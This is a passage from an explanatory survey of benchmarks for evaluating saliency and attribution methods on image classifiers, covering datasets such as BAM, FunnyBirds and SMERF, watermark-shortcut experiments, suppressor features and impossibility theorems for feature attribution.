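All these scores rest on the assumption that the network answers a question mainly from the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. If the network used other regions for other kinds of question, the maps should fit the masks better for colour. The scores hardly changed, with LRP's mass accuracy going from 0.85 to 0.87.

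This is reassuring, but the check is somewhat circular because it relies on the saliency maps that the benchmark is meant to test. Removing the other objects and asking the question again would be a more direct test. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a network may have to rule out a large cyan sphere nearby, and a faithful map might then mark both. Arras and colleagues mention shadows as another gap, since a shadow can reveal an object's shape but lies outside the mask.

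### Objects pasted into scenes

A benchmark can test explanations without an exact measure of how important each object is. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) only made sure that an object matters more to one network than to another. To build their benchmark, BAM, they cut objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. BAM has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 1,000 pictures of each combination, for a total of 100,000.

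Every picture has an object label, such as "dog", and a scene label, such as "bamboo forest". Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed parts of the pictures to confirm that the networks relied on different parts.

| Pictures in the test | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
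| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy. This evidence is stronger than what CLEVR-XAI has for its masks, because it comes from the networks' answers and doesn't involve a saliency method.

The main score, the model contrast score, compares the maps of the two networks for the same picture:

contrast = average attribution of the object for the object network − average attribution of the object for the scene network

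If the object's average attribution is 0.5 for one network and 0.1 for the other, the contrast is 0.4. A method that draws the outline of the dog for both networks scores about 0, even if the outline looks convincing.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was for identifying the scene. They trained ten scene networks, pasting dogs into every picture of one kind of scene for the first network, two kinds for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene when only bamboo forests contain dogs, but is no help once every scene has one. Removing the dogs from the bamboo forests lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% for the first network and from 95% to 93% for the last. Grad-CAM's attributions for the dog followed these drops closely. Guided backpropagation's attributions barely changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.

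Two more scores measure false positives, which are high attributions for things that don't matter. The input dependence rate uses the scene network trained on pictures with objects. It is the share of pictures in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers got before pasting. Random regions give about 50%, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. The score relies on the object mattering less than the scenery in each picture, but the accuracy figures show this only on average. An object pasted over blank sky may be an exception.

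For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the network's class scores almost unchanged. They then counted how often the attribution of that region changed by less than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much higher attributions in over 80% of the pictures after the dog was added. Yang and Kim treat these higher attributions as errors, which is reasonable if a map should show what changes the output. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog. The dog may have added evidence for a class in one place and removed an equal amount in another.

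Grad-CAM, which came last in CLEVR-XAI, had the best contrast score of the saliency methods here, possibly because the pasted objects are large enough for its coarse maps. Yang and Kim argue that BAM is an easy test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. They don't claim that a method that does well on BAM will also do well on ordinary photographs.

### Photographs in a grid

A mosaic test uses whole photographs and needs no outlines. The tester arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and computes a map for one of the classes. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, the score is

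positive attribution in the cell of that class / positive attribution in the whole grid

This is mass accuracy with one cell of the grid as the mask. In a two-by-two grid, a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. Arias-Duart, Parés and Garcia-Gasulla proposed a similar mosaic test, Focus, in the same year.

The score is fair only if the other cells contain no evidence for the class. Testers try to ensure this by choosing photographs that the network classifies with high confidence when they appear alone. But *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two dogs of different breeds in which one dog raises the network's score for the other dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs describes the network correctly but loses points. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) adds that a grid of photographs may be an out-of-distribution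 input.

Rao and colleagues solved the problem of the two dogs by changing the network. Normally the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network then averages over all positions to get one score per class. In DiFull, one of their settings, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own final classifier. The other cells can't affect that classifier's score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to detect methods that mark everything that looks like the class. DiPart, a less strict version, keeps the separate classifiers but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so some information can cross the borders between cells.

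They tested two common networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. On DiFull, Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the score. It gives each feature map a single weight averaged over all positions, so it cannot distinguish between the two. RISE also failed, because a random mask that reveals part of the relevant photograph often reveals part of another, and RISE then attributes the score to both.

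The gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, but this is weak evidence in their favour, because a cell with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero and so gets no attribution from them. On the ordinary grid pointing game, the same methods put positive attributions outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes DiFull and DiPart as stricter tests of faithfulness than the grid pointing game. They are stricter in that an attribution counted as wrong is certain to be wrong, but gradient methods pass them more easily.

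Rao and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's advantage on the grid pointing game comes from the layer at which people apply it. Grad-CAM usually explains only the steps after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients traces the output back to the pixels. When the researchers applied both methods at the last convolutional layer, the two did about equally well.

Blurring the map also helped Integrated Gradients. To see how this can happen, suppose the right cell has two pixels with attributions 5 and −2, and a wrong cell has two with 4 and −4. The score counts only positive values, so it is 5/(5 + 4) = 0.56. If the tester first averages the values within each cell, the right cell has 1.5 and 1.5, the wrong cell has 0 and 0, and the score is 1. On VGG11, a wide blur lifted Integrated Gradients above Grad-CAM, even though Integrated Gradients was still explaining the whole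 network. But the blur was 257 pixels wide and each cell only 224, so the blurred map shows which photograph mattered but little about which part of it did.

The same blur improved gradient times input on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that centres the numbers in a layer on zero, which scrambles their signs. Blurring also didn't help when they tested a VGG11 with this step. A mosaic score can therefore depend on details of the network that have little to do with how good the saliency method is in general.

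No mosaic test measures how a map distributes relevance within the correct cell. If that cell shows a cow on grass, a map that highlights the cow, one that highlights the grass, and one that covers the cell evenly all get a perfect score.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds to find out which part of an object mattered. It contains 50,000 drawings of invented birds for training and 500 for testing. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random to be the species. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

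The computer can redraw any bird without its beak and leave everything else in place, so there is no hole to fill. The beak's importance is how much the network's output for the species falls when the beak is missing. A tester adds up the map's attributions within each of the five parts and checks whether these totals correlate with the falls in output.

If a network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would still be unlike its training pictures. The training pictures therefore include birds with missing parts, and the correct output for such a bird gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Unlike in ROAR, the saliency methods explain the same network that was trained on the altered pictures.

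Removing one part at a time can still give the wrong answer if parts can replace each other. Suppose a species has a unique beak and a unique tail, and the network's output is the larger of two signals, one from each. The output is 1 with both parts present and stays 1 if either one is removed, so each gets an importance of zero. But removing both drops the output to 0. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. They defend this by arguing that most saliency maps also give each feature its own score and can't express such combinations.

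Another of their scores deals better with replaceable parts. Because they know all 50 species, they can list every set of parts that is enough to identify a bird. A network that is almost always right must use at least one of these sets. If the beak and tail are enough, a map that marks both gets 1 for that set, and a map that marks only the beak gets 0.5. The tester uses whichever set fits the map best, which can overrate the map because the network may use a different set. A map that marks every part would also get 1, so the benchmark has a separate score for marking irrelevant parts.

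The complete benchmark covers 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured birds, but the networks learned to ignore these additions and the measurements barely changed, so they kept the simple drawings.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, the same team (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth) later applied the idea to patches of a picture instead of drawn parts. They trained a network on pictures with one patch deleted, then deleted each patch in turn and checked whether deleting the patches with the highest attributions also caused the largest falls in output. This removes the need for artificial birds, but it still treats each patch separately.

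### Networks built by hand

In all the benchmarks described so far, the network learned its weights from data, so nobody knows every step of its calculation. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) avoid this in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* by setting every weight themselves. They build the network from logic gates. Each gate is a neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

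| Gate | Weights | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 only if both inputs are 1 |
| a OR b | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 if at least one input is 1 |
| NOT a | −1 | 1 | 1 only if the input is 0 |

The first convolutional layer detects small patterns of 3×3 pixels. The next three layers combine these into larger patterns, called concepts, such as one small pattern at the top left and another at the top right. Each picture is a three-by-three grid of places for concepts, and the last layers assign it to a class by a rule. One class requires a certain concept in one particular place, another requires it in exactly one of two places, and a third requires it to be absent from four places.

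To get the correct map, Brandt and colleagues trace the class score back through the gates. An AND gate passes its full influence to both inputs, while an OR gate divides its influence among the inputs that are on. At the first layer, they multiply the influence by the detector's weights and by the pixel values. If a concept counts against the class, they use 1 minus the pixel value instead.

The calculation is known exactly, but different maps can describe it correctly, depending on this choice of rules. For an OR gate with both inputs on, Brandt and colleagues give each input half of the influence. A removal test like the one in FunnyBirds would give both inputs zero, because removing either one would leave the output at 1. The gradient is also zero, because the weighted sum is 2 and a small change in it doesn't affect the output.

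Brandt and colleagues' rules also favour certain methods. The rules multiply influence by weights and pixel values, which is close to what gradient times input does. With signs ignored, Integrated Gradients scored 0.93 on their overall measure and gradient times input 0.86, ahead of the other twelve methods. The plain gradient scored 0.63 and Grad-CAM 0.33. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients, which darkens the picture, is ideally suited to classes that require a concept to be present.

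The detailed results are more useful than the ranking because they can be traced to particular gates. Grad-CAM marked every copy of a concept, including copies in places that the later layers don't use, the same fault that DiFull exposed. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were much better at finding pixels that count for a class than pixels that count against it. Precision measures how much of a method's attribution went to the right pixels. Both methods scored 0.70 on pixels that count for a class, but 0.44 and 0.47 respectively on pixels that count against it.

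No method fully explained a class that depends on something being absent. For the class that requires a concept to be absent from four places, Brandt and colleagues expect the map to mark those places. But an absent concept leaves its detector neuron inactive, and most methods don't trace an explanation back through inactive neurons. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to know why a scan was classified as healthy. It is less clearly an error if the user only asked which visible features contributed.

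*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extends the approach to a hand-built vision transformer. It reports similar faults, including that saliency methods mark every copy of a concept and do not indicate absent features. It also criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on guessed ground truths.

Nobody has to guess what a hand-built network learned, because it wasn't trained. But Brandt and colleagues say this approach made their network less realistic. A trained network rarely has weights of exactly 1 and −1 or one neuron per pattern, and a saliency method could work well on clean gates and still fail on a network with millions of overlapping features. The 2023 version also needed pictures with at most one concept in each place, because overlapping concepts would have made the correct map ambiguous even in this simple setting.

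### Masks that people draw

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term "ground-truth explanations", but for explanations that describe the pictures, not the network. It contains eight collections of pictures, for tasks ranging from recognising pets to finding tumours. In five of them, people marked the regions that explain the label. For lung scans, for example, a nodule counts if at least half of the radiologists marked it. The other three use the outline of the foreground object as a substitute for such marks.

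The benchmark compares maps with these masks using intersection over union and the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues call the result alignment and measure faithfulness separately, with the insertion score. That division is sensible, but the faithfulness measurement still has the usual weaknesses of insertion, which the masks can't correct.

A faithful map can get a low alignment score, as with the cows on grass. This can also happen if a network uses the background to tell men from women in photographs. CLEVR-XAI reduces this risk by using a background that carries no information, and BAM checks what its networks use by removing the object or the scene. Saliency-Bench uses photographs with ordinary backgrounds and provides no comparable check on what the classifier uses.

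Alignment is still worth measuring when the question is whether a model and its maps agree with experts. A hospital might reject a lung classifier whose maps regularly miss the nodules, whether the fault lies with the classifier or the saliency method. To decide which to replace, the hospital would need a test in which the classifier's reasons are known.

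## Do saliency methods reveal what a model has learned?

An experimenter can test a saliency method by training a classifier on pictures labeled by a chosen rule. If the trained network follows the rule on new pictures, a faithful saliency map should mark the objects the rule depends on. Several groups have run such experiments, and many of their maps depended more on what was visible in the picture than on what the network had learned.

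### Rules of rising complexity

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF from black 64×64-pixel pictures. Each picture has up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. This makes 12 possible combinations. They chose a rule, labelled the pictures by it and trained a network on them. The table gives four of their seven rules.

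| The answer is 1 if | Objects a map should mark in a picture with a B and both boxes |
|---|---|
| the large box is present | Large box |
| the letter is a B | Letter |
| both boxes are present | Both boxes |
| the letter is a B (pictures with a small box), or the large box is present (pictures without one) | Small box and letter |

A rule is simple if it involves one object and complex if it involves several. Complex rules stand for cases such as a network that recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove. To check that each network had learned its rule, Kim and colleagues tested it on new pictures of every combination. Accuracy was at least 90% on each, and usually close to 100%.

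Their main score is the share of total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, much like relevance mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. A method succeeds on a combination if this share is above 0.5.

With simple rules, most methods scored above 0.5 on average, though the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. But adding irrelevant objects to a picture drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. Complex rules lowered every method's scores. Only one version of LRP succeeded on all the combinations for a complex rule, and only for the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but it highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so nobody could have worked out from its maps which rule a network followed.

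The black background probably helped methods that multiply by pixel values, because they give black pixels a score of zero. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst scores were far below 0.5, even with simple rules.

One weakness of their answer key is that it counts only visible objects. Under the last rule in the table, a picture with a large box and no small box gets the answer 1 partly because the small box is missing. The key lists only the large box as relevant, so a map that gave the empty background some credit would lose points.

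### Cues planted in photographs

Planting a cue in real photographs is harder, because the network can use the original objects instead. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues deal with this by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the objects no longer predict the label. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture with one of the two new labels. A network that gets over 95% of new pictures right must be using the cue.

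Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, added noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The relevant area was everywhere the cue could appear, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other label.

All the attribution should have fallen in the altered area, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a uniform map. A target of 100% may be too strict for some cues. A network might detect a change in brightness by comparing the altered area with its surroundings, and a faithful map would then mark both.

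That excuse doesn't apply as well to watermarks, where the maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks check for the watermark and output the other label by default if they don't detect it. They add that LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily create one where there is none. A map for a picture without the watermark may therefore mislead people about the reason for the prediction.

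They also tested whether the maps followed a gradual change in how useful the cue was. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right when it has the cue. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue, and at most 0.8 with only the bird. Averaging what each source adds over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

cue: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] / 2 = 0.35

bird: [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.15

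The cue should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution. This minimum falls from 100% to 50% as r rises from 0.5 to 1. Only the maps for watermarks followed this pattern, mainly those made by SHAP. SHAP was also better at marking watermarks that were easy to see, although developers need the most help with cues they would otherwise overlook.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their saliency method before using it to analyse a real model. They should train another model that has to use a known cue, then check that the method marks that cue.

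### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared 16 saliency methods with four kinds of map that don't depend on the network: the outputs of two edge filters, random numbers, and the picture itself. Each picture contains a T-shaped or L-shaped figure, or both, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, each picture has either a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right. In another task, the figures appear in different positions and orientations. In the XOR task, every picture contains both figures, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

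No saliency method was best overall, and popular methods often failed to clearly beat the random maps or the edge filters. Results varied a lot between networks that solved the same task. On backgrounds of smoothed noise, an edge filter outperformed nearly every saliency method in the XOR task and the task with moving figures. The 2018 comparison with edge detectors had already shown that some saliency maps looked like edge drawings.

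The edge filter did well partly because the smoothed noise in the pictures has few sharp edges, so the filter marks little except the figure. *XAI-TRIS* also warns that the moving figures stood out more than objects in real pictures usually do. Because the filter did well without using the network, a high score in these tasks is weak evidence that a method explains the network. The saliency maps may still have contained information about it.

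Most methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with ordinary noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a pixel beside the figure carries information about the noise over the figure. A network can use that pixel to remove some of that noise, and a saliency method may mark the pixel even though it isn't part of the figure.

### Does a feature that cancels noise deserve attribution?

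Such a pixel is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. For example, the background lighting in a photograph may not indicate which object is present, but a model can use it to correct the object's brightness.

Suppose a model has to tell dogs from cats using two features:

a = signal + noise

b = noise

The signal is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The noise is −2, 0 or 2, each equally likely for both animals. Two pictures can then have the same value of a:

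| Animal | Signal | Noise | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The best model computes a − b, which is the signal, and is always right. A model that uses only a can be right at most two-thirds of the time, and one that uses only b can do no better than chance, because every value of b is as common for dogs as for cats.

For the cat in the table, gradient times input scores a as 1 and b as −2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same scores. b would therefore appear on the map as the main reason for the answer "cat", although b = 2 is no more common among cats than among dogs.

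Haufe's group, whose members wrote *XAI-TRIS*, considers this an error. They hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with what the model predicts. Otherwise, they argue, the maps can mislead the people who use them. A biologist who wants to know which features are related to a disease would waste time on b. Someone searching for shortcuts might see a highlighted watermark and try to stop the model from using it, which could make the model worse if it uses those pixels only to subtract the watermark from the picture. The group also objects to faithfulness scores based on removing features, because those scores reward methods for marking suppressors.

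People who want a map to be faithful to the model reply that b belongs on it because the model uses b. If b went from 2 to 0 in the cat picture, the model's output would change from −1 to 1, which is the wrong answer. An engineer needs to know this if the sensor that measures b might break. A map that left out b would also be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish explaining a prediction from explaining good performance. They accept that a white border added to pictures at random might influence a prediction, but argue that a method that explains performance should ignore the border because relying on it can only hurt performance. This is right for a randomly added border but not for a suppressor such as b, which raises the highest possible accuracy in the example from two-thirds to 100%.

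The association rule also has trouble with the XOR task. Each figure is equally likely to be light or dark in both classes, so either figure alone is as uninformative about the class as b. *XAI-TRIS* still counts both figures as important because its definition also includes features associated with the class "by construction". That is sensible, but it makes excluding b harder to justify, since b also helps determine the answer when combined with another feature.

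b deserves attribution if the question is what the model uses, but not if the question is what is related to the label, so a single score can't answer both. Adding a statistical test to the explanation can separate the two kinds of feature. A feature that the model uses but that has no association with the label may be a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point to existing methods that combine a model with such tests. They also acknowledge that a model can fail on new data if a suppressor's behaviour changes, which gives engineers a good reason to know about suppressors even when biologists don't need to.

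### Would the watermark have appeared anyway?

In a well-known 2019 result, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark when a network classified images of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the map seemed to show that the network had learned this shortcut. In the main experiment in *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned the shortcut.

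They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- Confounded: a pale, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: the same watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- No watermark: the original photographs.

They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

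| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they must have relied on the watermark. They also used the animals, since they still reached 0.863 without watermarks.

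Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were Deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients), and LRP with the ε-rule and with the αβ-rule. For comparison, they used an edge filter and the brightness of the picture itself. Their measure is

relative importance = average absolute attribution per watermark pixel / average absolute attribution per pixel of the whole picture

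A value of 1 means the watermark area gets no more saliency than an average part of the picture. The researchers set out five hypotheses before interpreting the results.

| Hypothesis | Expected relative importance of the watermark area |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: maps mark what predicts the label | Highest after confounded training, and similar whether or not the test picture has the watermark, because its absence is also informative |
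| Suppression: maps also mark what cancels noise | Clearly higher after balanced training than after training without watermarks |
| Outliers: maps mark what is new to the network | High mainly for watermarked pictures after training without watermarks |
| Salience: maps mark what stands out in the picture | High whenever the test picture has a watermark, with little effect of training |
| Null: none of these explains the maps, or several do together | No single pattern |

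The results for pictures of cats were as follows, and those for dogs were similar.

| Method | Confounded training, watermark in test | Balanced training, watermark in test | Training without watermarks, watermark in test | Confounded training, no watermark in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
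| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

All five methods marked the watermark after every kind of training, and most strongly in networks that had never been exposed to one. The LRP map in the 2019 story could therefore have highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

Clark and colleagues measured how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. When networks trained without watermarks were also included, training explained 8% to 31%, but mostly because the watermark got more attribution when it was new to the network. The informativeness hypothesis predicts the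 opposite. Clark and colleagues favour salience as the main explanation but accept that informativeness and novelty also have some effect.

They repeated the experiment with the pixel values inverted, so that dark pixels had high values and light ones had low values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε-rule now gave the watermark area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same after confounded and balanced training. Deconvnet and LRP with the αβ-rule still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives light pixels less attribution when their values are low, which fits this reversal. Some of the attribution that seemed to come from the salience of features therefore came from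 their high pixel values, and a different baseline might change this.

In a second study, with photographs of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a watermark. Most methods gave more attribution to lightness when the pictures were brighter, regardless of how the model was trained. Deconvnet was the exception, because its scores changed with lightness only after confounded training, when lightness helped to predict the class.

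### What the watermark measure leaves out

Relative importance uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the watermark counts for or against a class. Suppose four watermark pixels score 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one network and 2, −2, 2 and −2 in another. The average absolute score is 2 in both, but the signed scores add up to 8 in the first and 0 in the second. Confounded training might give the watermark's scores a consistent sign while balanced training gives them mixed signs, and relative importance would not detect the difference. Sundararajan and Taly similarly objected to using unsigned maps in the randomisation tests.

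Averaging hides other differences. The watermark has 1,983 pixels, so if a network relied on only one letter, averaging over all of them would dilute that letter's score. Dividing by the average for the whole picture also removes any difference in the overall size of the scores. Averages of 4 for the watermark and 2 for the whole picture give the same result as averages of 2 and 1. The measure also doesn't compare the watermark with the animal, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge may sometimes get as much attribution or more.

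These objections limit the conclusion, but they don't justify the usual way of reading a saliency map. People often look at unsigned heatmaps, where a watermark with two or three times the average attribution will probably catch their attention. Only user studies can show what they conclude from it.

A more serious objection is that the study mainly tests whether maps follow what predicts the label in the training data, which isn't the same as what influences the network's output. For networks trained without watermarks, AUROC in the balanced test fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when the pictures were watermarked. The watermark evidently disturbed their outputs, so a faithful map should give it some attribution. The balanced networks are stronger evidence against the maps, because watermarks hardly affected their performance, yet their maps gave values close to those for the confounded networks.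 Even the balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to cancel the watermark out. Comparing each network's output for the same picture with and without the watermark would show how much attribution the watermark deserved.

### An impossibility theorem

Experiments leave open whether using existing methods better could solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for some questions it can't. Their theorem covers methods that are linear and satisfy the completeness axiom, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

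A user may want to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value, such as whether a small change to a watermark pixel would affect a diagnosis. A model with one feature shows why completeness doesn't help answer this question. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the real input be x = 1, and consider three functions that equal 0 at the baseline.

| Function | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope near x = 1 |
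|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, with the output equal to x | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at x = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |

The attribution is 1 in every case because the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. But increasing x slightly would raise the output of one function, lower that of another and leave that of the flat one unchanged. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which function produced it.

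The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range that the user is asking about. A black baseline usually does.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and differently farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

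If a rule uses the attribution to tell apart any two kinds of local behaviour, such as reacting to the watermark pixel and ignoring it, the rates of correct answers it can guarantee for each kind add up to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time for each kind.

This is a worst-case result, since a guarantee has to hold for every model the conditions allow. Trained models could be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a random value of a and a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

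The researchers also trained networks on eight real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weak evidence about watermarks, because they changed one pixel at a time and a single pixel rarely matters much. The theorem also extends to groups of features.

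*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for strongly correlated features, for which no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't rule out every use of attribution methods. Most of these methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, including in the three functions above. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete and linear, though that is no evidence that they work. Integrated Gradients can still be used for its original purpose, which is to divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features. The flat function is much like the one that exposed the gradient's saturation problem. An attribution of 1 correctly describes what produced the output, but it would mislead a user who took it to mean that a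 small change would matter.

To find out how a particular change affects a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. This works well for a watermark that someone already suspects. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, developers can't anticipate every artefact in a dataset, and they use saliency maps largely to find the ones they haven't thought of. A map can still suggest where to look, provided someone then alters the marked region and checks the output. Unmarked regions are a bigger problem, because a score of zero from a complete and linear method doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, and nobody has a reason to test that feature.

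## Can the benchmarks themselves be trusted?

Like psychologists who test traits such as intelligence, people who test saliency methods are trying to measure something nobody can observe directly. Psychologists check whether a test is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what its designers intended. A scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies these ideas to the scores given to saliency methods, and several other groups have run similar checks.

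### Sixteen benchmarks without an agreed winner

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed 16 image benchmarks with a known or partly known right answer, including BAM, CLEVR-XAI, FunnyBirds, SMERF and several mosaic tests. The benchmarks covered 32 explanation methods, and different methods came out best on different benchmarks. Most of the papers that introduced these benchmarks had not reviewed the earlier ones, so the disagreement had gone largely unnoticed. All three researchers had helped build benchmarks on the list, so they had little to gain from this result.

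The benchmarks rarely cover the same methods, which explains part of their disagreement. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM appear most often, each in 11 of the 16 benchmarks. LRP appears in 7. Thirteen of the 32 methods appear in only one. If LRP ranks first in one benchmark and another left it out, the two results don't conflict.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also found that certain methods never come first, which they think may mean these methods are unreliable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if each of 16 benchmarks has one winner, at least 16 of the 32 methods must go without a win, however good they are. There is more reason to doubt a method that was included in many benchmarks and never came first, but it could still have come second every time.

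Self-explaining networks offer a better check because they produce their maps as part of their calculation, whereas a post hoc method can misdescribe a network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore expected self-explaining networks to get the best scores. Only two of the 16 benchmarks included any, FunnyBirds and the mosaic test by Fresz and colleagues, and in the mosaic test they did not score best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the mosaic test has a reliable ground truth only if the network is very accurate.

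Another explanation may lie in how Fresz and colleagues score maps. Each of their mosaics contains four photographs, two of them from the class being explained. One score, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two photographs, as in the grid pointing game. Another, specificity, is the share of the attribution on the other two photographs that is negative.

| Map | Right photographs | Wrong photographs | Precision | Specificity |
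|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +1 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 0/1 = 0 |
| B | +6 and −4 | +4 and −6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

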